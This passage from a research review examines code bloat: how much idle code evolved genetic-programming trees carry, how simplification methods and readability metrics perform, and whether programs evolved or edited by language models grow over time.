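*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* measures how much can be removed from evolved trees that fit curves to real data. The paper calls the evolved tree the genotype and the part that determines its behaviour the phenotype. To extract the phenotype, the method records the output of every subtree on the training data, finds subtrees with matching outputs, and replaces the largest with the smallest. This reduced the average tree to between a half and a third of its original size.

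The available figures count different things:

| Source | Programs | What counts as idle | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brameier | Linear programs for curve fitting, 200 generations | Structural introns | About 80% |
| *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* | Trees for five regression tasks, 100 generations | Code removable without changing outputs on the training data | About 50–67% on average |
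| Langdon | One logic tree from generation 400 | Introns and code beneath constants | 99.3% |
| Langdon | Ten Fibonacci trees after 1,000 generations | Nodes where adding 1 changes no test output | 92.5–99.97% |

The high figures come from large trees with no practical limit on their growth. In Langdon's logic runs, the code that affected the output stayed fairly stable while the trees grew and shrank. At generation 500 of one run, this code was nearly the same in every tree of the population, so the idle share depended mostly on how much idle code had built up.

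The regression trees behaved differently in that their phenotypes also grew over the generations, though much more slowly than the full trees. This is probably because a fitted formula, unlike a solution to the logic task, can nearly always get slightly better. If so, removing the idle code would not keep evolved formulas short indefinitely.

### Ways to simplify a program

*Simplification of genetic programs* (Javed, Gobet and Lane, 2022) surveys methods for shrinking evolved trees. It leaves out linear GP partly because removing idle code there is "quite straightforward". That is true of structural introns, but not of the +1 and −1 in the example above.

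The oldest approach is to simplify the code with rules of algebra and logic. A rule can replace A × 0 with 0, or reduce "if a > 0 then b, else b" to b. Such rules preserve the program's behaviour on every input if they are valid for the arithmetic it uses. But an expert has to write them, the order of application can change the result, and they miss equivalences that no rule covers.

Numerical methods run the program and compare values instead. Kinzett, Johnston and Zhang, in *Numerical Simplification for Bloat Control and Analysis of Building Blocks*, developed one as an alternative to size limits, rewards for short programs and algebraic rules. If a node adds 0.000001 to 300,000,000, a numerical method can remove the addition and the subtree that computes the smaller value, even if that subtree is large. Javed and colleagues class this as exact simplification, which overstates its precision,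 because the method ignores any contribution below a chosen threshold.

The phenotype method also compares values, and it would simplify the +1 and −1 example. The tree for (x × x + 1) − 1 gives the same outputs as its subtree x × x, so the method replaces the whole tree with that subtree. But it can only reuse what the tree already contains, so it cannot turn x + 1 + 1 into x + 2 unless x + 2 already appears in the tree.

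A third approach is pruning by test. The system deletes a piece of the program or replaces it with a constant, runs the tests again, and keeps the change if the score is no worse. Brameier describes a version that tries each instruction in turn. With n instructions and m test cases, it takes on the order of m × n² steps, which he considers too slow to use during evolution. It also cannot remove any of the three instructions left in the example, because deleting the +1 changes the output to x² − 1, and deleting the final instruction means nothing writes to r0.

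Brameier's remedy is to try deleting every combination of instructions, but a program of 30 instructions has more than a billion combinations. Even this would not shorten the example, because deleting both the +1 and the −1 leaves the square in r1 unless the first instruction is also changed to write to r0.

Any of these methods can run during evolution or afterwards. Simplifying at the end affects only a few finished programs and cannot disturb the search. Simplifying during the run also limits bloat, but it takes computing time. Javed and colleagues warn that it can also reduce the variety of programs and trap the search in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. They favour simplifying every few generations and choosing programs by size as well as fitness.

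The survey gives almost no figures for how much each method shrinks programs. It reports that random pruning by Eva Alfaro-Cid and colleagues significantly reduced average tree size without loss of fitness, but not by how much. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* reports that exact simplification shrank trees by a factor of two to three. It also tests approximate simplification, which treats two subtrees as equal if their outputs are close. This made trees 10 to 20 times smaller on average. The average fitness of the population improved, but the best programs got worse, and with coarser approximation they made virtually no progress over the run. In one example from a data set on concrete, exact simplification removed a subtree multiplied by zero, while coarser approximation reduced the whole formula to a single node, which was of little use for the task.

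### Why no procedure finds all of it

When programs can contain loops, no tool can always tell whether an instruction is idle. For any program P that does not touch r0, we can build a new program that sets r0 to 0, runs P, and then sets r0 to 1. If P finishes, the last instruction changes the output from 0 to 1. If P runs forever, the last instruction never runs and is idle. A tool that could always identify idle instructions could therefore tell for every program whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. The Python programs that language models write can contain loops, so the proof applies to them.

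Many GP programs have no loops and always finish, so a procedure could in principle find all their idle code, as Brameier notes. Reducing an expression to its smallest equivalent is still very hard. A Boolean formula that can never be true simplifies to "false", so a perfect simplifier would also determine whether any given formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The known exact methods for solving it can take exponential time in the worst case. Removing all introns also does not guarantee the smallest program. Two consecutive r0 = r0 + 1 instructions both do something, but a single r0 = r0 + 2 could replace them.

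Running tests avoids these difficulties but answers a narrower question. Brameier gives two definitions of idle code for this reason. Under the stronger one, an instruction has no effect on any possible input. Under the weaker one, it has no effect on the test cases. Take the formula

x² + x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

and test it on 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last term is zero each time, so a pruner would delete it and every test would still pass. At x = 4, however, the full formula gives 44 and the shortened one gives 20.

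Deleting the term may well be an improvement, since x² + x is probably what the user wanted. Javed and colleagues cite work by Thomas Helmuth and others in which simplified programs did better on new data. But the two formulas are not equivalent, and the tests cannot show which one is right when x is 4. Deletion is riskiest for branches that handle rare cases. One method in the survey marks the nodes that run during testing and removes the rest as dormant. Javed and colleagues call this exact, but it would also remove a branch for an emergency that never came up in the tests.

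The phenotype method has the same limitation, even in its exact form. It treats two subtrees as equal if their outputs agree to about five decimal places on the training data. Training used 70 per cent of the 103 rows in the concrete data set, so the method compared subtrees there on about 72 examples.

Tests prove equivalence when they cover every possible input, as in Langdon's logic task. But a program with 64 binary inputs would need about 18 quintillion tests.

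### What is left for a reader

In the logic tree from generation 400, a tool could discard more than 99 per cent of the instructions without changing any output. Such padding hides the working code, but once a tool has identified the padding, nobody has to understand it.

The working code is harder to deal with, because it can be far more complicated than the task requires. The effective part averaged 497 nodes in Langdon's main logic run, where the task was to pick one of four data bits. Using the same operations, the expression

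(s AND q) OR ((s NAND s) AND p)

returns q if s is 1 and p if s is 0. Three copies of it, one choosing between the results of the other two, solve the whole task in 25 nodes. The evolved core was thus about twenty times longer than necessary, even after Langdon had excluded introns and everything beneath a constant.

A short program can also be tangled. Brameier illustrates data flow with a nine-instruction program that has three Boolean registers. Registers a and c start with the values p and q, respectively, and the output is the final value of a.

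| Instruction | Value written |
|---|---|
| b = c AND 1 | q |
| c = NOT a | not p |
| a = c OR b | (not p) or q |
| c = b AND b | q |
| b = c OR 1 | 1 |
| a = a AND c | q |
| c = a AND b | q |
| b = a OR c | q |
| a = b OR c | q |

The backward pass keeps all nine instructions, yet the program only copies q to the output. To see this from the code, a reader has to track which of several values each register holds at each point. Brameier also shows that if the sixth instruction reads b instead of a, the second and third instructions become structural introns, even though they are unchanged. The output is still q, so a test would not detect the change. The program is an illustration, not a sample of evolved code, but evolved linear programs reuse registers in the same way.

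There is very little direct evidence on how readable simplified programs are. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* concludes that phenotypes make GP models "much better interpretable", but its experiments measure size, fitness, diversity and the make-up of the trees, and nobody had to explain or use a simplified formula. Most of the methods that Javed and colleagues survey also measure complexity by the number of nodes. Two use running time instead, which is no closer to measuring understanding.

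The survey mentions some work with people. Marco Virgolin and colleagues collected human feedback on mathematical formulas, trained a model to predict how interpretable a formula is, and had GP optimize for predicted interpretability as well as accuracy. This makes human judgement part of the search but does not test whether simplifying a bloated program helps someone understand it. In experiments with simple two-person games, Lun Ai and colleagues found that machine-learned explanations helped people only when the explanations had an appropriate level of complexity. Javed and colleagues call it an open question whether the same is true of GP programs.

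## Is longer code harder for people to understand?

Removing the idle code from an evolved program makes it shorter, but that helps a reader only if shorter code is easier to understand. Researchers have spent decades comparing a few standard measures of human-written code with how well readers understand it.

### Measures of size and complexity

The simplest measure is the number of lines of code. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a program, usually one more than the number of branching points. Halstead volume treats a program as a string of tokens (names, numbers, operators and punctuation) and combines its length with its vocabulary:

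V = N × log₂ n

Here N is the number of tokens and n is the number of different tokens. Nesting depth is the largest number of loops and conditions around any one line. The company SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 to measure how understandable code is. It adds a point for each loop, condition or other break in the linear flow, and another point for each level of nesting around that break.

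Here again are the two tests for whether n is a power of two, a bit trick and a loop:

```
return (n & (n - 1)) == 0
```

```
while n % 2 == 0:
    n = n // 2
return n == 1
```

| Measure | Bit trick | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1 | 3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Halstead volume | 38 | 55 |
| Nesting depth | 0 | 1 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 0 | 1 |

All five measures rate the bit trick as simpler. It works because a power of two has a single 1 in binary. Subtracting 1 turns that digit into 0 and every digit below it into 1, so the two numbers never have a 1 in the same place. None of the measures reflects whether a reader knows this.

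The measures can also disagree about which of two pieces of code is more complex. In an example from *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020), a loop containing a condition adds 2 to cyclomatic complexity and 3 to Cognitive Complexity, while a switch between three cases adds 3 to cyclomatic complexity and 1 to Cognitive Complexity. Many other measures exist. *Cognitive-Driven Development Helps Software Teams to Keep Code Units Under the Limit!* (2022) cites a survey that found more than 300 code metrics in the literature from 2010 to 2015.

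### How well the measures predict comprehension

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so experimenters record how long people take, how many questions they answer correctly, or how difficult they say the code is. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues gave 50 Java methods to 63 students and professional developers and compared the results with 121 measures, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity. None of them captured understandability well. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that only one of the 121 correlated with the time people took, at a weak 0.11, and only eight correlated with their ratings, none more strongly than 0.13. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.)

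Cognitive Complexity did better when Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested it on data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations:

| Measure of comprehension | Experiments | Average correlation with Cognitive Complexity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

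People took longer over complex code but got almost as many answers right, perhaps because the extra time made up for the difficulty. The correlation between complexity and time doesn't show that branching and nesting slow people down, because code with more branches is usually also longer, so there is more to read.

A few small studies compared several measures on the same code. In a brain-imaging experiment with 12 snippets, Norman Peitek and colleagues found that lines of code had the weakest correlation with how hard people were concentrating, and that Halstead's measures did better. Nadia Kasto and colleagues found that, in first-year programming students' exam answers, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated with how well the students worked out a program's output by hand, but not with how well they explained its purpose, which is also part of legibility.

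In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five experienced engineers to rank eight Java methods by difficulty. The methods were all 18 to 22 lines long, so length can explain hardly any of the difference in difficulty between them. The engineers then read one another's anonymous reasons and revised their rankings twice. By the end, all five agreed on the order of 21 of the 28 possible pairs, and they contradicted one another on only four. They ranked a method that checks whether a project name is valid among the easiest, and one that computes an angle from two coordinates among the hardest. Reading one another's reasons may have pulled the rankings together, but the engineers had already agreed on 13 pairs before that.

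Arvan and colleagues also gave the methods to 44 students to find out which tests of comprehension match expert opinion. The best match was the time students needed to predict a method's output for a given input, which had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the engineers' ranking. Questions about syntax, such as whether a variable appears in a condition, had a slightly negative correlation. A study that relies on such questions may therefore not be measuring understanding.

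Language models provide another candidate measure, perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the code. Earlier work had found that readers tend to be confused at tokens with high perplexity. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, tested whether perplexity also predicts how hard whole snippets are to understand. The correlations with human difficulty were between 0.13 and 0.33, and none was statistically significant. They also examined 171 changes that developers had accepted because they made code easier to understand. Perplexity was higher before the change in only 47 per cent of cases, no better than chance.

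### A formula for interpretability

The studies so far took an existing measure and checked it against people. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, worked in the opposite direction and fitted a measure to people's answers. Their online survey drew 334 responses, each with eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated mathematical formulas. Some questions asked for the output for given inputs, or for the matching graph. Others asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it is always defined. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted this equation to the result, as a percentage:

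interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5m − 3.4f − 4.5c

The size ℓ is the total number of variables, constants and operations, and m is the number of operations. Of these operations, f are non-arithmetic, such as sine, and c is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation applies directly to the result of another.

The formula sin(cos(x)) has only three nodes but scores 66.2, lower than the sum a + b + c + d, which has seven nodes and scores 76.2. Adding another variable to the sum lowers its score by 0.9 points. Wrapping sin(cos(x)) in a third such function lowers its score by 8.6 points, about as much as adding nine or ten terms to the sum.

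The equation is a rough guide. It accounts for about half of the variation in the answers, and Virgolin and colleagues fitted it to only 73 data points, each pooling the answers about similar formulas. The formulas were small, with trees no more than four levels deep. For a purely arithmetic tree, the predicted score falls below zero at around 175 nodes, so the equation cannot describe GP trees with thousands of nodes. Within its range, though, it shows that the kinds of operations and how they are nested matter much more than the number of nodes.

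Virgolin and colleagues compared GP runs that used this equation with runs that minimised the number of nodes instead. On 13 data sets, the equation led to formulas that were as accurate or significantly more accurate at the same level of trade-off. They call these formulas "arguably more interpretable". A second survey could have tested this claim.

### When an agent writes the code

Someone who has to approve evolved code commissioned the program but did not write it. People who program with AI agents are in a similar position, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well they understand their own code. The data came from 54 computer science students who had 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board in which each player places two symbols per turn.

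Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the students to one of two tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the students' files directly and let them accept or reject each change. The other was a chatbot that could not see their files and gave only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code. They could not look at it, apart from the snippets that the questions showed.

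| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the second question, so agent users could barely recognise their own code. They were also much worse at explaining what parts of it were for, but just as good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. This exception is worth taking seriously because Arvan and colleagues found that questions about behaviour matched expert judgement much better than questions about what a piece of code contains.

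Agent users had built the game faster and more accurately. All the students, including the agent users, then had 20 minutes to add features with the chatbot. The agent users started with better code but did only about as well as the others. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who understood their code better also extended it more successfully.

The agent users' JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, against 83 for chatbot users, probably because they met more of the requirements. Comments took up 13 per cent of the lines in agent users' files, against 7 per cent for chatbot users. Among the 27 agent users, those whose files had fewer lines, a lower share of comments and a lower Halstead volume scored better on the comprehension questions.

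This is a correlation, and Balepur and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They tested each measure separately because the measures rise and fall together, so the data cannot show which of them matters. Students who knew more about web development also understood their code better, and they may have steered the agent towards more concise code. The questions may favour short files, because half of them tested recall and a short file contains less to remember. Some students said that comments had made the code easier to extend. An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning people a long or short version of the same program.

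### Thompson's circuit

An evolved design can be small and still be hard to understand. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) describes the best-known example, a circuit he evolved on a reconfigurable chip. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, where each of the 100 cells could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours and pass signals on. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, although the cells react in nanoseconds and the tones repeat about a hundred thousand times more slowly. The genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 designs and scored each one by running it on the chip itself. After about 4,100 generations, the best design worked perfectly.

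Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every connection leading to the output and discarded everything with no path to it, which left about half of the circuit. Next he fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and kept each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells were needed.

These two steps resemble the methods for removing idle code from programs. Tracing connections corresponds to Brameier's backward pass, and fixing cells corresponds to pruning by test. The two steps gave conflicting results on this circuit, because some cells had no path to the output but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them. One of these cells was crucial, even though its output was not connected to anything. He suspected that the cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling,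 neither of which appears on a circuit diagram.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. Moving the design to another part of the same chip reduced its fitness by about 7 per cent.

Thompson explained that human designs are easier to follow because engineers divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately and restrict how those parts interact. Nothing in the evolutionary process required either. Unintended interactions are less of a risk in ordinary software, because an unused variable in a Python program normally cannot affect the next line. But programs can also depend on things outside their text, such as leftover files or the speed of the machine, and counting lines would not reveal these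 dependencies.

### Reading is not auditing

Readable code can still hide a fault. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to make a database lookup reject any value other than True or False. An agent added a check to reject any value "not in (True, False)". The line is short and clear, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check lets 1 through.

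Guo and colleagues studied how a reviewer's ability to catch such faults depends on the evidence it is given. They collected 154 attempts by an agent running on GPT-5.4 to fix real software issues. The official tests showed that 101 were defective, most often because something was missing. The reviewers were six language models, and no people took part.

With only the changed code to go on, the smallest model accepted all nine incomplete patches in a trial set, and GPT-4.1 caught just 27 per cent of defects. The full record of the agent's work was much longer, but it was not the best input for any of the six models. Guo and colleagues then organised the material into notes on what had changed, what the task required and what might be missing, without checking whether the notes were correct. In a further condition, they added the results of the official tests. These are the figures for four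 of the models on 122 patches:

| Reviewer | Unchecked notes: defects caught | Unchecked notes: good patches rejected | Official results: defects caught | Official results: good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

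With unchecked notes, the models that caught more faults also rejected more good patches. With test results, most of the models could tell good patches from defective ones. But the same tests had determined which patches counted as defective, so even a perfect score showed only that a model could read the test results. Guo and colleagues therefore present these figures as an upper bound.

They also built a review process that replaced the official tests with automatic error checks and new tests written by a language model, and left the remaining cases to the smallest reviewer. This process caught 76 per cent of the defects but rejected 66 per cent of the good patches. When a patch failed one of the new tests, rejecting it was right 82 per cent of the time, but when a patch passed them, accepting it was right only 30 per cent of the time.

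These percentages may not apply to human reviewers, for whom there is only indirect evidence. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion for code written by AI agents than for code written by people. The extra rounds could mean that the code was harder to follow, that it contained more mistakes or that reviewers were more suspicious of it. The number of rounds also doesn't show how many faults the reviewers found or missed.

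### What size can stand in for

Size is more useful for comparing two programs than for judging one. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, trained ten types of model on about 12,500 human judgements of 150 Java snippets. Models that predicted how people would judge a single snippet often did no better than simple baselines, such as always giving the most common answer. Models that predicted which of two snippets people would find easier to understand beat the baselines in 96.8 per cent of set-ups. These models used many features besides length and compared different snippets rather than successive versions of one program, so the result only indirectly supports using size to compare a program with its ancestors.

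Length is the most reliable guide to readability when the two versions being compared do the same job in the same style. If a program grows from 100 lines to 1,000 without doing anything new, a reviewer has about ten times as much to read. Size alone is also enough to judge extreme cases, since nobody will read a tree of 15,000 nodes in full. A drop in size is harder to interpret, because it could come from deleting code that has no effect, deleting helpful comments, or replacing a plain loop with a bit trick.

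The time people need to predict a program's output is a much better measure of legibility than the program's length, but measuring it requires human participants. Auditability depends so heavily on the available checks that counting how many of a program's requirements have a reliable test would probably be more informative than counting its lines.

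## Does code evolved by language models grow too?

Code evolved by language models usually grows too, but in the runs studied so far it has grown far less than in long GP runs, and on some tasks hardly at all. Most of the evidence comes from three studies from 2025 and 2026. Their findings differ on how serious the growth is, partly because they measured different programs in different ways. The causes also differ from those in GP, because a language model can add code even without selection pressure.

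### How much the programs grew

Pelleriti and colleagues made the broadest measurement. Their 121 runs cover four search frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks, with 100 iterations per run. Six tasks are mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles into a square, and ten are C++ problems from programming contests. In each run they followed the best program found so far and compared it with the seed, the program the run started from. These are the median ratios at the end of a run:

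| Tasks | Length compared with seed | Number of numeric constants compared with seed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Programming contests | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |

A typical mathematics run would therefore turn a seed of 100 lines and 20 constants into a program of 133 lines and 34 constants. Constants increased faster than lines, so a reader also had more constants per line to account for.

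Most variants are dead ends, so a hundred iterations produce far fewer than a hundred generations. The median chain of parents from the final best program back to the seed had six links in mathematics and four in the contest problems. If the typical mathematics program grew by a third over six successful edits, each edit made it about 5 per cent longer on average.

These figures track the best program so far, which changes only when a better one is found, so every increase in length came with some improvement in score. They therefore cannot show growth without improvement, the clearest form of bloat. In GP, much of the growth came after scores had stopped improving.

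Some of the growth may have been unnecessary. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and used a standard optimiser to adjust a handful of constants in each, with 24 evaluations per program and no changes to its structure. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score. Those runs could therefore have reached the same score without the code they added later, though the researchers don't report how much code that was.

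*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) analyses all the programs in a run, not just the best, for two kinds of system. LLaMEA writes complete optimisation algorithms and keeps one program at a time, replacing it when a new one scores better. Evolution of Heuristics evolves shorter functions in a population of four. Between them, the systems worked on three tasks: minimising unknown mathematical functions, packing items into bins as they arrive, and finding short round trips through a set of cities.

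The number of tokens in the code rose consistently over the LLaMEA runs, most clearly when GPT-4o wrote it. More complex programs tended to score better at function minimisation and bin packing, but worse at the round trips.

The positive correlations are weak evidence that the extra code helped. Length and score both tend to rise during a run, so they would correlate even if the added code did nothing. That shared rise cannot explain the results on the round trips, where code also became more complex over time but the more complex programs did worse. This is closer to bloat than anything in the mathematics runs. For Evolution of Heuristics, however, no feature of the code correlated strongly with performance on the round trips. In function minimisation, more deeply nested code correlated with better scores when GPT-4-Turbo wrote it and with worse scores when GPT-4o did.

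### Lines that come back

Language models also delete a lot of code during evolution, but they later add much of it back. Pelleriti and colleagues compared each added line with the lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines matched a deleted line, typically one removed five iterations before.

One run shows how this happens. The task was to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. The program used simulated annealing, a search method that accepts fewer bad moves as it cools. The model changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and four iterations later the old line reappeared. It disappeared again four iterations after that and returned after another five.

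The share of repeats rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some increase is to be expected, because as deleted lines accumulate, a new line is more likely to match one. The 30 per cent may also overstate exact repetition. The main text describes the repeats as identical to the last character, but according to the appendix, the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments and spacing.

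This churn helps explain how a contest program can be edited for 100 iterations and end up about as long as it began. When a model keeps swapping one version of a line for another, the code changes but does not get longer.

Edits that make a program shorter or tidier do not seem to make up much of the search. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model assign each edit one or more of nine labels. They report that tuning constants and refining existing routines take up most of the search, and neither pruning nor refactoring is among the main types of edit. Composition, which adds a new component while keeping the existing ones, often occurs together with tuning. It was also 1.21 times as common among the edits leading to a run's final best program as among all edits. They report no such excess for pruning.

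Pruning can raise the score, though. In one run on the triangle problem, the model deleted the final phase of the search and adjusted several constants, and the score rose by 0.067. In the paper's cleanest example of tuning, on the same problem, changing one constant raised the score by 0.015. Pelleriti and colleagues picked both examples by hand, so neither shows what pruning usually achieves.

Refactoring should not normally change the score. But in the paper's example, moving a type definition above the code that used it raised the score by 9,248 points, probably because the parent program had failed to compile.

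### Growth from one edit to the next

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) asked in *CODEEVOLVE* whether their open-source system suffers from uncontrolled code growth. They analysed 18,756 programs from nine runs, three on each of three mathematical problems. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote all the code. They compared each child program with its parent, counting only non-blank lines in the part that the model could change.

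| Measure | Circle packing | Point placement | Autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median change from parent to child | +15 lines | +4 lines | +16 lines |
| Accepted edits that did not lengthen the program | 35.6% | 45.2% | 37.1% |
| Correlation between fitness and length | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Average length of the best programs | 167 lines | 215 lines | 250 lines |
| Median length in the population | 181 lines | 146 lines | 186 lines |

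Assumpção and colleagues conclude that their edits can restructure a program "without consistent evidence of uncontrolled bloat". The final programs support this, since none of these lengths is extreme. The edits support it less, because more than half of the accepted edits on all three problems made the program longer. In circle packing, the median edit added about 8 per cent to a program of typical length, and ten such edits in a row would add 150 lines.

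The additions might not build up in this way, for two reasons. Many runs start from a trivial program, such as a function that returns zero, so the first edits have to add a lot of code, and the medians combine these early edits with later ones. A median also doesn't reflect how large the reductions are, and a few big cuts could cancel out many small additions.

The analysis does not plot program length against time, so it leaves open whether growth levelled off or would have continued in a longer run. Assumpção and colleagues recommend using program length as one of the features by which the system sorts its archive, because the best programs were longer than usual on two of the problems. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) already counters growth by combining a length limit in the prompt with selection for shorter code.

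### Growth from selection and growth from the operator

Subtree crossover leaves the average size of GP programs unchanged, so by the size equation any growth has to come from selecting larger parents. A language model can make the average child longer than its parent, which adds a second source of growth:

change in mean size = (mean size of selected parents − mean size of population) + mean change from parent to child

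The part in brackets is selection-driven growth, and the last term is operator-driven growth. If the programs in a population average 100 lines, the selected parents average 104, and the model adds an average of 6 lines to each parent, the next generation will average 110 lines. Selection accounts for 4 of the 10 extra lines and the model for the other 6. With subtree crossover, the last term would be zero on average.

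The circle-packing runs of Assumpção and colleagues help to separate the effects of selection and the model. Longer programs were no fitter in these runs, and the best programs were slightly shorter than the typical one, so selection can hardly have favoured length. The median edit still added 15 lines, so most of the growth probably came from the model. On the autocorrelation problem, longer programs were fitter and the median edit added 16 lines, so selection and the model probably both contributed. These inferences rest on data pooled over whole runs, and the correlation between length and fitness may have changed during a run.

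Language models also tend to add code outside evolutionary search. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, compared repairs by five models with human developers' repairs to the same software, using 197 tasks that all five models had solved. In an average task, the models left in place 28 to 35 per cent of the lines that the developer had deleted. The models had edited the correct file for more than 92 per cent of these deletions, so failure to find the right file rarely explains why they left the lines in.

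The models often put a condition around old code instead of removing it. In one example, the developer deleted an obsolete assignment, while the model moved it into an "else" branch. Ebrahimi and colleagues had another language model classify the repairs, and 29 per cent of those that passed the tests followed this pattern. Of these, 61 per cent were longer than the developer's repair.

Ordinary tests do little to discourage models from leaving old code in place. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's repair, and added a check that the old code was gone. Of 136 attempts by four newer models, 86 passed the original tests, but only 57 of those also passed the new check. Some of the other 29 may have been legitimate alternative solutions. An evolutionary system that scores only behaviour also does little to discourage leftover code.

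The tendency is not universal. Ebrahimi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 200 tasks that required only deletion. The weakest of twelve models succeeded on 18 per cent of them and the best on 79 per cent. Most failures left required deletions unfinished, but when GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 failed, they more often removed the right code and then deleted or changed something else. *More is More* (2024) also found mixed results in simple tasks. Most models preferred to even out two Lego towers by adding a brick, and some preferred to make palindromes by adding letters, but some of the same models tended to shorten summaries when improving them.

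### How instructions change the amount of code

The size of the operator's contribution also depends on the prompt. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour, each starting from the code saved by the previous one. The task, model and evaluator stayed the same, but the short statement of values in the agent's instructions varied. One statement, based on openness to change, told the agent to prefer bold transformations to small adjustments, while another emphasised conservation.

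On a contest problem about drawing a polygon, the average length of the final programs varied more than fourfold:

| Statement in the instructions | Average final length |
|---|---|
| Openness | 1,771 lines |
| No values | 949 lines |
| Unrelated text of similar length | 869 lines |
| Conservation | 395 lines |

Each average covers ten runs. The unrelated text made little difference, so the content of the statements mattered more than the length of the instructions. The experiment also had no population of competing programs to select from, although the agent could test its changes and decide which to keep. The differences therefore come mainly from the kinds of change the agent chose to make.

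The same instruction can produce useful extra code on one task and surplus code on another. On the polygon problem, agents with the openness statement wrote longer programs than those with no values and scored significantly better, while agents with the conservation statement scored worse. On the sliding-tile game 2048, the openness statement again led to longer programs than no values did, but not to better scores. Across all the runs on that game, longer programs scored slightly worse.

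### Mutation without selection

In GP, bloat disappeared when Tackett chose parents at random. The closest equivalent for language models is an experiment by Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) in *Mutation Without Variation*. They told a model to change a program, and the changed version became the next parent regardless of its quality. Each chain of changes ran for 300 steps. The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a small language with conditions, loops and sequences of actions.

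Gurkan and colleagues tested whether the model would keep producing new program structures. They reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the shape of its tree but omits details such as whether the agent turns left or right. They tried 50 versions of the instruction on each of three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 87 per cent of these, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons. The median was about 10, compared with about 143 for random GP mutation. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

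The paper does not report program length, but its results limit how much the programs can have grown. Two programs with the same skeleton have the same number of nodes, so the programs in a chain with ten skeletons can have at most ten sizes. With the instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", 30 chains averaged 1.7 skeletons, so most of those programs cannot have changed size. Repeated editing by a language model does not necessarily make code longer and longer.

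Other chains had more room to grow. An instruction that asked for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 skeletons. The choice of model mattered as much. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same skeleton throughout some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. Without data on length, we cannot tell whether these chains grew. The comparison with GP does not help either, because Gurkan and colleagues limited the GP trees to a depth of four.

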